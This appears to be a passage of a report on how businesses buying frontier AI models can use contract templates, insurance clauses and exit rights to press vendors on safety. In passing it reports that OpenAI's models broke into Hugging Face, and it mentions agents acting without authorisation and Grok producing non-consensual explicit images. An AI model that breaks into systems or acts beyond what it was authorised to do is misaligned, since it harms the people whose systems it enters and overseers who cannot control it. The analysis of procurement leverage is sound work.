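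The private templates have a few named users. Twelve Labs uses the Bonterms AI clauses, and Atlassian publishes a Bonterms agreement for sales through online marketplaces, though that agreement is not about AI. Both companies are vendors. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 toolkit work for companies such as Caterpillar rather than law firms, but this doesn't prove that those companies have obtained its terms, least of all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

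ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists the AI provisions entering ordinary contracts: limits on data use, bans on training, ownership of output and duties to disclose AI use. These mostly protect the parties' data and property.

### Why a template gives little leverage

A buyer can use a template to decide what to ask for, but the vendor can still refuse. If a company that spends $50,000 a year with Anthropic sends it the 59-page toolkit, reviewing the document could cost more than Anthropic's profit on the account. Anthropic would probably offer only its standard agreement, and the company would have to accept it or buy elsewhere. Banks obtain audit rights because DORA requires them, whereas the template is voluntary for both sides.

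A weak template could make negotiation harder. For example, a vendor that accepts the Bonterms clauses can say it already follows a neutral standard, although that standard omits model safety. Sanchez-Graells similarly warns that the EU clauses could make public buyers complacent.

Shared wording makes a clause cheaper for customers to request and for vendors to accept. Suppose a vendor needs $20,000 of legal and technical work to decide whether it can accept a new incident clause. If 100 customers each propose their own version, that work could cost $2 million. If they all use the same text, the vendor does most of the work only once. A small company could also request a clause that its own lawyers would never have had time to write.

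Common wording would also make refusals easier to compare. If one developer accepted a standard incident clause and another rejected it, buyers could see the difference without reading two long contracts. But this works only if enough important customers ask for it. Artificial Lawyer's *Bonterms* (2022) made the same point about contract standards in general, which need support from key market participants to succeed. The large banks that negotiated with Anthropic over data retention could provide that support by adopting a short safety addendum and letting other companies copy it.

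## Insurance requirements in AI supply contracts

Few buyers have the skill or access to judge how safely a vendor develops its models. A buyer could instead require the vendor to hold liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose money if the vendor's models caused harm. But many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, and the largest AI-specific policies pay about $50 million. That amount could matter to a start-up that sells software built on Claude, but it is tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe or the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic.

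### How an insurance clause works

Many companies refuse to deal with suppliers that can't prove they have insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A typical clause states which kinds of insurance the supplier must hold, how much, for how long, and how it will prove its coverage. General liability insurance pays for bodily injury and property damage, cyber insurance for data breaches, and technology errors and omissions insurance for losses that a faulty product or service causes. The law firm Fenwick explains that such policies used to cover AI implicitly. For example, a policy that covered software errors could pay whether or not AI had caused the error.

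Suppliers usually prove they are insured with a certificate that summarises their policies and limits, but it may not show the exclusions. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes an exclusion that removes cover for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". An AI company with that exclusion could produce a certificate for $50 million of cover and have almost none for claims about its products.

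For the clause to make a vendor safer, several things have to happen:

1. The vendor buys insurance that it would not otherwise have bought, because it wants the buyer's business.
2. The insurer examines the vendor's safety practices and can tell good ones from bad.
3. The insurer charges a careful vendor less, or refuses to cover a vendor that doesn't meet a standard.
4. The vendor finds it cheaper to improve than to pay more or lose the customer.
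5. The insurer keeps checking, and can refuse a claim if the vendor broke the policy's conditions.

LawAI describes most of these tools and the main objection to relying on them, which is moral hazard. A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Insurers limit this by making the company pay the first part of each loss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

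### The 2026 exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered three exclusions for generative AI, which insurers may add to their liability policies.

| Form | What it excludes | Example of a claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | A shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the customer |
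| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The chatbot falsely calls a customer a thief |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | A ladder maker's AI-written instructions cause a fall |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content such as text or code, and so includes every frontier model. The exclusion applies even if a company supervised its model carefully, so it gives the company no extra reason to do so.

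The insurer W.R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including errors and omissions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else. CSIS points out that the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because someone suing it mentioned AI.

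It is still unclear how many policies contain these exclusions, and no count appears to be public yet. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and cites a report in The Information that regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers with permission may not use it, however. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer quoted by Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how common the exclusions are.

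A buyer should also check its own insurance. A company that builds an application on OpenAI's models could have to pay its uncapped indemnity to OpenAI out of its own funds if its insurer adds a broad AI exclusion at the next renewal.

### What insurance OpenAI and Anthropic hold

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon. According to Carrier Management (2025), another source gave a much lower figure, and all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses from lawsuits.

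PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has also discussed setting aside investors' money in a "captive", an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can ensure money is available for claims, but it doesn't bring in an outsider who might refuse to insure an unsafe vendor. An insurance clause should therefore require an insurer that the vendor doesn't own.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to its October 2026 share prospectus (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In the prospectus, Anthropic also disclosed rising costs for insuring its directors and officers. The company warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The limits of those policies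 do not appear to be public.

Anthropic also warned that insurers might lack the expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This matters to a buyer because an insurer without that expertise can't tell a safe vendor from a dangerous one. Companies list many remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Aon's Kevin Kalinich has also said that the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity to cover companies that develop models.

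### Policies written for AI

A few insurers now sell policies for AI. Munich Re has sold one, aiSure, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system misses it. Armilla, backed by two syndicates at the Lloyd's insurance market, covers up to $25 million of losses from poor performance, invented facts and regulatory violations. AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage.

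AIUC ties its insurance most directly to safety. Customers must have their AI agents certified under AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard, and outside testers evaluate the agents every quarter. AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss, so it has a better incentive than an auditor who earns the same fee either way. But AIUC created the standard and profits from selling the insurance, and no independent study appears to show that certified agents cause less harm. CSIS presents AIUC-1 favourably, but Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the research.

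These policies mostly concern how well a particular product works. An insurer might test whether a bank's agent approves fraudulent invoices, but it would have little reason to test whether the underlying model could help a stranger build a weapon. It would also find that hard to judge. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to some of them, and so had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A vendor could help by giving an insurer's experts the same access it gives outside evaluators.

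No frontier vendor is publicly known to have accepted a contract clause that requires AI-specific insurance, though some may have accepted ordinary insurance clauses in private contracts. The only AIUC policyholder that CSIS names is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic helped write a July 2026 report with AIUC on insuring AI agents, but this isn't evidence that either company bought a policy or promised a customer that it would.

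### A $50 million policy and a $100 billion loss

Suppose a bank pays a vendor $2 million a year, and the vendor holds a $50 million liability policy. Contracts usually cap the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, so the bank could recover at most $2 million. The policy generally doesn't raise that limit, because liability insurance pays only what the vendor owes. The cap doesn't apply to third parties, but they may have to share the policy. If one failure harmed 1,000 people equally, the policy would provide $50,000 for each.

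The policy's limit also determines which dangers the insurer cares about. The example below uses invented figures and assumes the vendor would be liable for the whole loss.

| | Payment agents make costly errors | A model helps someone carry out a catastrophic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Total loss | $40 million | $100 billion |
| Average loss per year, for everyone | $4 million | $100 million |
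| Average cost per year, for the insurer | $4 million | $50,000 |
| What the insurer saves per year if the vendor halves the risk | $2 million | $25,000 |

The insurer could afford to cut the premium by up to $2 million a year if the vendor halved the risk of payment errors. It could offer only $25,000 for halving the risk of the attack, even though that would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year. This smaller discount would hardly pay for a serious outside evaluation. It would rise to only $150,000 with a $300 million policy, the figure reported for OpenAI.

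The vendor would have to pay the other $99.95 billion itself, until it ran out of money. That liability gives it a much stronger reason to prevent the attack than any discount from its insurer would.

Even for small harms, the discount may not influence the largest vendors. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $50 million in less than seven hours, so it could easily pay for a loss of that size without insurance. A start-up that sells hiring software built on Claude probably couldn't, and would have more reason to do what its insurer asked. But it may struggle to find cover. For example, an AI extension that the insurer AXA XL launched in 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but not users of services such as ChatGPT.

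### Have insurers made other industries safer?

Insurers have improved safety in some industries. Fire insurers founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building rules. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. But fires and car crashes are common, so insurers had plenty of data, and an inspector can easily see whether a building has sprinklers. Governments also helped by writing fire codes into law and making car insurance compulsory almost everywhere in the US.

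Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is worse. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed as private regulators. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. CSIS credits cyber insurers with determining how companies protected themselves, but later accepts that they charged for risk without getting companies to reduce it. The study's more pessimistic view seems better supported.

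The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears that insurers won't cover AI are exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. They may well be right, but the cyber insurance market grew without improving security much.

Trout argues that insurers could be especially useful in preventing catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers put less pressure on companies to prevent those. This seems to contradict the example above, but Trout's proposal depends on a law that would require leading developers to insure specifically against catastrophes. Trout would prefer them to use a specialised insurer that they own together, and the law would bar each from simply using its own captive insurer.

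The July report with AIUC outlines a similar system, modelled on US nuclear insurance. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would cover losses in the low tens of billions, and the government would backstop both. If the pool stood to lose $20 billion in the attack above, halving the risk would save it $10 million a year. Developers that paid into the pool would also have a reason to object when a rival was careless. A single buyer can't create such a system through its own contract.

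### A draft insurance clause

A buyer could still ask for the following:

> (1) During this agreement and for three years afterwards, Vendor will hold at least $50 million a year of liability insurance from an insurer it does not own or control. The insurance must expressly cover injury, property damage and financial loss caused by Vendor's AI systems, including actions that nobody authorised and incidents during testing. (2) At signature and each renewal, Vendor will give Buyer a certificate, the text of every AI exclusion, and a summary of the insurer's safety conditions and of any evaluation it required. Vendor will tell Buyer within five business days if the cover ends or claims use up half of it. (3) Vendor's liability cap is the higher of twelve months' fees and $50 million. (4) If no suitable insurer offers this cover on reasonable terms, Vendor will show Buyer the insurers' refusals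 and their reasons, and buy the closest cover available. (5) If Vendor breaches this clause and does not correct it within 30 days, Buyer may terminate for cause. Vendor will refund prepaid fees for the unused period and cancel the remaining minimum commitment.

The first paragraph mentions unauthorised actions because some policies cover only what a "user" does. CSIS warns that a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent that acts on its own. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, that company asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, twice the limit in this clause.

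The third paragraph lets the buyer benefit from the policy, but a frontier vendor would probably refuse it. If a thousand customers had the same term, a single failure could make the vendor owe them up to $50 billion, and its one policy would cover at most $50 million of that. A start-up with a few large customers might accept it.

With OpenAI or Anthropic, the buyer could give up the third paragraph and concentrate on the second and fourth. These companies can pay a $50 million claim themselves, so the buyer benefits more from the insurer's findings than from the coverage. If several insurers examined a vendor and refused to cover its agents, the buyer would want to know why before giving those agents access to its systems.

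## Termination rights, switching costs and buying from several vendors

If an insurer's refusal, a failed test or an incident notice alarms a buyer, the buyer's main recourse is to move its spending to another vendor. Most of Anthropic's customers can do this at short notice, but a customer with a minimum commitment to OpenAI usually has to keep paying. Even the freedom to leave gives a buyer little influence over safety unless its spending matters to the vendor, a rival offers something better, and the vendor believes the buyer would leave.

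### What Anthropic disclosed about its customers

In its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic told investors that much of its revenue came from customers without long-term commitments, and that its contracts let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst called the revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual".

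An amended filing in November added figures through the end of September. The table draws on Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and the investment research in Sacra's *Anthropic*.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue under contract but not yet earned | $13.8 billion |
| Payments due within a year under purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing | $69.8 billion |
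| All such commitments, some running to 2045 | $895.4 billion |

Customers had committed to pay Anthropic less than it earned in a single quarter, and about a fifth of what it must pay out over the next year. If many of them left at once, Anthropic would be in serious trouble.

Anthropic depends less on any single customer than it used to. Its two largest customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025, but no customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). The five largest together provided about 25% in those nine months and 21% in the third quarter. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million.

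Anthropic is also trying to make leaving harder. Kahn reports that the company offers enterprises lower prices in return for multi-year minimum commitments they cannot cancel. Its contracted revenue rose by 28% between June and September. A buyer should ask for safety terms before signing such a commitment, because it will have much less to offer afterwards.

### How a buyer can leave

| | OpenAI's standard agreement, May 2025 | Anthropic's commercial terms |
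|---|---|---|
| Buyer wants to leave without giving a reason | Must wait until the term ends | May leave at any time |
| Buyer wants to leave over a breach | The breach must be material and still uncured after 30 days | The same |
| Vendor wants to leave without giving a reason | Must wait until the term ends | May leave with 30 days' notice |
| Unpaid minimum commitment | Due at once, unless the buyer terminates for cause | Not mentioned |
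| Access after termination | Ends immediately | Ends on termination |
| New list prices | Apply 14 days after posting | Apply 30 days after posting |

The table leaves out OpenAI's two narrow termination rights, which have five-day deadlines. According to a ConductAtlas summary, the 2026 version of OpenAI's terms still makes fees non-refundable and minimum commitments non-cancellable.

Anthropic's published terms let a customer leave at any time, but a non-cancellable deal would presumably override that right, at least with respect to payment. A company that signs one should check whether it can still end the contract over a safety failure.

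Anthropic's right to end a contract without a reason can also hurt buyers, because thirty days' notice is less than many companies need to test a replacement. OpenAI's standard agreement gives it no such right, but in 2026 it announced that it would wind down access for Cursor, a major customer that makes coding software. It did so because it doubted that SpaceX, after a deal with Cursor, would use OpenAI's technology within OpenAI's terms. Beam, which sells AI agents, reports that Cursor had about $2.6 billion in annualised revenue and got eleven weeks to adapt.

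Prepayment weakens a buyer's position further. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow the company to suspend or terminate a customer's credit balance when it suspends or terminates the customer's use of the services under the agreement. A buyer that might want to leave can limit this risk by buying credits in small amounts.

The cheapest exit is usually to let the contract expire, as long as the buyer meets OpenAI's 30-day deadline for refusing renewal. The same deadline applies if the buyer wants to buy less, and OpenAI may then reduce the buyer's discount. OpenAI's version of the contract for US federal agencies keeps the discount provision but leaves the 30-day deadline out of its renewal clause, so a company could reasonably ask OpenAI to remove the deadline from its contract too.

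### Leaving a $12 million commitment after ten months

Suppose a company commits to spending $12 million over 36 months, in monthly payments of $333,333. After 10 months, when it has paid $3.33 million, it learns that the vendor released a model without finishing the promised safety tests, and it wants to end the contract.

| Contract | What the company still owes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms, with no commitment | Only its bill for past use |
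| OpenAI's standard agreement, if the company stops using the service | $8.67 million over the next 26 months |
| OpenAI's standard agreement, if it ends other than by the company's termination for cause | $8.67 million at once |
| The same agreement, with a clause that makes the failure a material breach | Nothing more, if the company can prove the failure |

In the first row, the company promised no minimum, so it would have spent whatever it liked until then. In the second, it pays for both a service it no longer uses and a replacement from another vendor. If the replacement costs the same, the company spends $17.3 million over the remaining 26 months instead of $8.67 million.

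The company should not simply stop paying, because OpenAI could then terminate for breach and demand the whole remainder immediately. At an interest rate of 8%, payments spread over 26 months cost about $7.9 million in today's money, so letting the contract run is about $0.7 million cheaper than paying the remainder at once.

The company could argue that a demand for the full remainder is a penalty because OpenAI would save the cost of serving the company, and California courts do not enforce penalties. OpenAI would answer that the company promised a minimum in exchange for a discount and would owe that minimum even if it never used the service. OpenAI's argument looks stronger when both sides are businesses with lawyers.

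The standard agreement doesn't define "material", so an arbitrator might well decide that skipping a biological weapons test was a minor breach for a company that uses the model to write product descriptions. If a clause on safety breaches states that skipping a listed test is a material breach, the company only has to prove that the vendor skipped it.

A company that leaves and then fails to prove the breach has abandoned its own contract and will probably owe the $8.67 million. If it has a 60% chance of proving the breach, its expected bill is about $3.5 million, before legal fees. The clause should therefore name events that a document can prove, such as a missing test report.

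A shorter contract would give the company much of the same protection without any safety clause. Suppose the three-year commitment earned a 10% discount. With one-year contracts at full price, the same usage would cost $13.33 million over three years, but a company that left after month 10 would owe only the remaining two months of that year, about $0.74 million. On these figures, one-year contracts are cheaper on average if the company thinks there is more than a 15% chance it will want to leave then.

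Some finance chiefs prefer short commitments for commercial reasons. Michael Levine of the digital asset company Fireblocks told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The software company ServiceNow, however, signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) cites a report that the deal includes a revenue commitment.

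Short contracts expose the buyer to price rises. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes current AI usage as partly subsidised and predicts that pressure from public investors will end the subsidy. A buyer that wants a fixed price for three years will probably have to commit to a minimum purchase, and it then needs a right to end that commitment early.

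### A clause for leaving after a safety breach

A buyer could ask for this in the order form:

> (1) Each of the following is a material breach that Vendor cannot cure: (a) releasing a model before completing a test listed in this order; (b) sending a required incident notice more than two days late; (c) making a materially false statement to Buyer about Vendor's safety tests.
>
> (2) Within 120 days of learning of such a breach, Buyer may either terminate for cause or keep the contract and reduce its remaining minimum commitment by up to half, at unchanged prices.
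>
> (3) If Buyer terminates, it owes no further minimum commitment, and Vendor will refund prepaid fees and unused credits. At Buyer's request, Vendor will continue the services for up to six months at the same prices, and Buyer will pay only for what it uses.
>
> (4) If Vendor disputes the breach, Buyer will pay the disputed part of the minimum commitment into escrow until an arbitrator decides.

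The choice in the second paragraph makes the clause easier to use. A company that depends on a model will rarely abandon it over one late notice, and the vendor knows that. But the company could cut its spending commitment the same week without changing any software. In the example, the vendor would lose up to $4.33 million in guaranteed revenue.

The third paragraph replaces OpenAI's rule that access ends immediately, which would otherwise force the buyer to finish switching vendors before giving notice. A buyer may have good reason to keep buying from a vendor it no longer trusts. A bank that switched off its fraud checks overnight would hurt its own customers, and the vendor's failure may not concern the model the bank is using.

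Vendors may object most to the escrow, since a buyer that regrets its commitment could invent a breach to stop paying. The buyer could offer to pay interest and the vendor's legal costs if it loses the dispute.

### What makes switching costly

Redirecting requests to a different model can take a programmer less than a day. Most of the switching cost comes from testing whether everything still works.

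Prompts are one reason it is hard to switch vendors. A company may have spent months learning how to word instructions so that one model returns an invoice in the right format and leaves uncertain fields blank. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions. Agents are harder to move, because a small difference in how the new model uses a search tool or a database can change every later step. After switching, the company has to repeat its tests, including any that a regulator expects.

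A company that switches vendors also needs a new data processing agreement, another security review and perhaps the new vendor's approval for zero data retention. It may have to tell its own customers that a different vendor will handle their data. Employees who have built their routines around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, will work more slowly for a while with OpenAI's Codex.

Suppose the company in the example above has 40 programs that use one model, and adapting and retesting each takes 150 hours of work at $100 an hour. Switching would cost $600,000, which is less than two months of fees and about 7% of the $8.67 million it would still owe. Its contract is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the work of adapting its software, though that work would be the main obstacle for a customer with no commitment.

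A buyer usually can't recover the cost of switching from the vendor, even if the vendor caused the move. Anthropic excludes "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services" from the damages a customer may claim. If Anthropic broke a safety promise and the customer had to pay a rival 20% more, the customer would bear the difference. A buyer could ask for an exception that covers reasonable switching costs, up to the liability cap, if the vendor breaks a safety promise.

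Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue already comes through cloud companies, whose discounts can make it harder or easier for a buyer to switch AI developers. A company that has promised to spend $50 million with Amazon Web Services loses money if it moves its AI work to another cloud. But OpenAI's models on Amazon's Bedrock service also count toward that promise, so the company could replace Claude with one of them and keep its discount. A buyer that wants to be able to leave a developer may therefore do better to commit its spending to the cloud company, after checking which models count.

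### How many companies use several vendors

Surveys from 2025 suggest that most companies added models more readily than they replaced them. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had switched vendors in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had changed nothing. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. The survey found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier, and that agents were making companies more reluctant to switch.

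Both samples are small, both sponsors own shares in a vendor, and the market has changed a lot since. Axios reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the corporate card company Ramp. That could happen without anyone leaving OpenAI, because a company can pay both. Sacra describes companies using both and moving work back and forth as new releases change which model does a task best.

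Having several vendors does not always make it easier to drop one. DesignRush reports that the clothing company Gap runs its marketing on three AI vendors, but each handles a separate part of the work. If Google Cloud, which organises the data and generates the content, failed a safety test, the other two could not necessarily take over. A buyer can credibly threaten to leave only if it has a second model that it has already tested on the same task.

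One common recommendation is to use a router, software that sends each request from a company's programs to one of several models. Beam quotes the software writer Gergely Orosz, who advised companies in June 2026 to use models behind a router because relying on a single vendor had become riskier. A router makes the technical switch trivial, but the company still has to keep its prompts and tests up to date for each model. It might reduce that work by supporting a second model only for its most important tasks.

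Using two vendors also increases the risk to outsiders. Each account gives criminals another set of credentials to steal, and a vendor that sees only half of a company's requests is less likely to notice a pattern of misuse.

### What the EU Data Act covers

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers in the EU some legal help with leaving a vendor. It regulates "data processing services", which include cloud computing and most online software. A frontier model offered through an API probably qualifies, though the definition concerns access to shared computing resources and lawmakers wrote it with cloud services in mind.

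The Act requires the contract to let the customer start switching for any reason, with no more than two months' notice. The vendor must then help with the move and keep the service running during the transition, which can normally last up to 30 days, or up to seven months if a faster move is not technically feasible. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, vendors may not charge for the switching process itself, including data transfer.

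| What the customer wants to take along | Does the Data Act help? |
|---|---|
| Its stored prompts and the model's replies | Yes, in a format that software can read |
| The examples it used to customise a model | Yes |
| The customised model | Probably not, because it would reveal the vendor's trade secrets |
| Equally good results from the new model | No. Only providers of basic computing infrastructure must help the customer achieve comparable results |
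| Release from a minimum commitment | Uncertain |

The last row matters most for leverage. The Act's definition of switching charges excludes early termination penalties, so a vendor could argue that it can still charge for the rest of a minimum commitment. The customer would reply that the Act also prohibits contractual obstacles to switching, and that a bill for 26 months of unused service is such an obstacle. OpenAI makes an exception to its non-cancellable commitments where the law requires one, so the outcome would depend on what the Act requires. A European buyer should settle the question in its order form.

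The Act's transition period helps a buyer that lacks the kind of exit plan EU law requires of banks. But it applies only after the buyer has decided to leave, and it gives the buyer no information about whether the vendor is safe.

### When a threat to leave would move a vendor

Losing the company in the example would barely affect Anthropic. The company's $4 million is 0.006% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which is about $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. It would take about 170 such companies to put 1% of that revenue at risk. The 250 customers that pay at least $10 million each have more leverage because together they pay at least $2.5 billion a year, but only if they ask for the same terms.

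A small customer may matter more when a salesperson has a quarterly target to meet or the vendor wants a well-known name in a new industry. That could help the customer obtain a clause that requires little work from the vendor, such as one entitling it to a copy of each incident notice. It is unlikely to persuade the vendor to delay a release.

The buyer also needs a better vendor to switch to. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, customers could point to OpenAI, which had kept offering what they wanted. But under the standard agreements, a company that left Anthropic over a skipped model test would have no contractual right to testing at OpenAI either.

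Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a credible alternative on price and privacy. Sacra reports that the American company Fireworks hosts the Chinese model Kimi K3 on servers in the United States with zero data retention. But Fireworks did not train the model and cannot promise how Kimi's developer will test the next one. Anyone can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a buyer worried about misuse would struggle to present switching to one as a safety improvement.

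Finally, the vendor must believe the buyer might leave over a safety failure. Suppose one company spends $12 million a year with a single vendor, and the vendor sees a 2% chance that the company would leave after such a failure. The vendor's expected loss is $240,000. A second company splits the same amount between two vendors and has tested both on every important task. If each vendor sees a 20% chance that this company would move its $6 million to the other, each vendor's expected loss is $1.2 million. The second company therefore has five times the leverage over each vendor, even though it spends half as much with each.

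These probabilities are invented. A company can also split its spending among too many vendors. If it divided $12 million among twelve, each could easily ignore it, and it would probably also lose its volume discounts.

Buyers can also influence a vendor by refusing to adopt a product. Mowshowitz lists the data retention problems with Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and stronger competition. Refusing a new model is much easier for a buyer than abandoning one it already uses, so vendors have more reason to expect it.

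### Scarce computing capacity

A vendor with more demand than it can serve loses less when a customer leaves, because it can sell the same computing power to another customer. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, which helped turn the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Even Google agreed to lease computing power from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to DesignRush.

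DesignRush also puts Google's backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts at nearly $460 billion. That figure probably overstates the shortage, because a backlog normally includes services ordered for later years. Vendors also still compete on price. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. It would be unlikely to have accepted that loss if customers had been waiting for every available chip.

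When capacity is scarce, a vendor can choose between customers, and it would prefer one that signs the standard agreement. Anthropic could free some capacity by enforcing its rules. It told investors that customers who were breaking its policies or terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Buyers may gain leverage later if Anthropic's growth slows. Anthropic has to pay for much of its future capacity whether or not anyone uses it, so each departing customer would then leave it with idle machines. One of its largest deals, an agreement with SpaceX, could cost it up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Fried reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A customer that asks for a similar right, limited to safety failures, is asking for less than Anthropic obtained from its own supplier.

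### Buyers that have left

No large private company is publicly known to have left a frontier vendor because of how the vendor tests or releases models. The clearest private example is Brainpool, a small AI company that explained its move away from OpenAI in a post titled *Choosing Ethics Over Hype*. It cited the departure of OpenAI's safety researchers, OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War and its introduction of advertisements. The post also promotes the performance of rival models, so safety was probably only part of the reason. Losing such a small customer would have had little effect on OpenAI.

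Larger moves have had commercial causes. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra summarises. Bloomberg's *xAI Sends Engineers to Client Sites to Win Business from OpenAI* (2026) reported in March that the payments company Shift4 planned to replace ChatGPT with xAI's Grok after xAI sent engineers to its offices. Earlier that year, Grok had caused an international scandal by producing explicit images of people without their consent, as Techzine's *xAI sends engineers to companies in competition with OpenAI* mentions. The scandal did not stop Shift4 from choosing xAI, though Shift4 may have examined the problem and been satisfied.

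The US government is the most prominent customer to have left a vendor over its safety conduct, and it left because it wanted fewer limits. TechTarget reports that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons when it signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, although the contract was worth more than 4% of its 2025 revenue, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

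OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI defended the deal partly by pointing out that the military would use its models in classified work only on cloud networks, where it is easier to cut off a system if something goes wrong. OpenAI evidently thought it had to show that its contract was at least as safe as the one Anthropic had lost. Private buyers could use this rivalry by asking both companies for the same safety term and, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, telling each what the other had offered.
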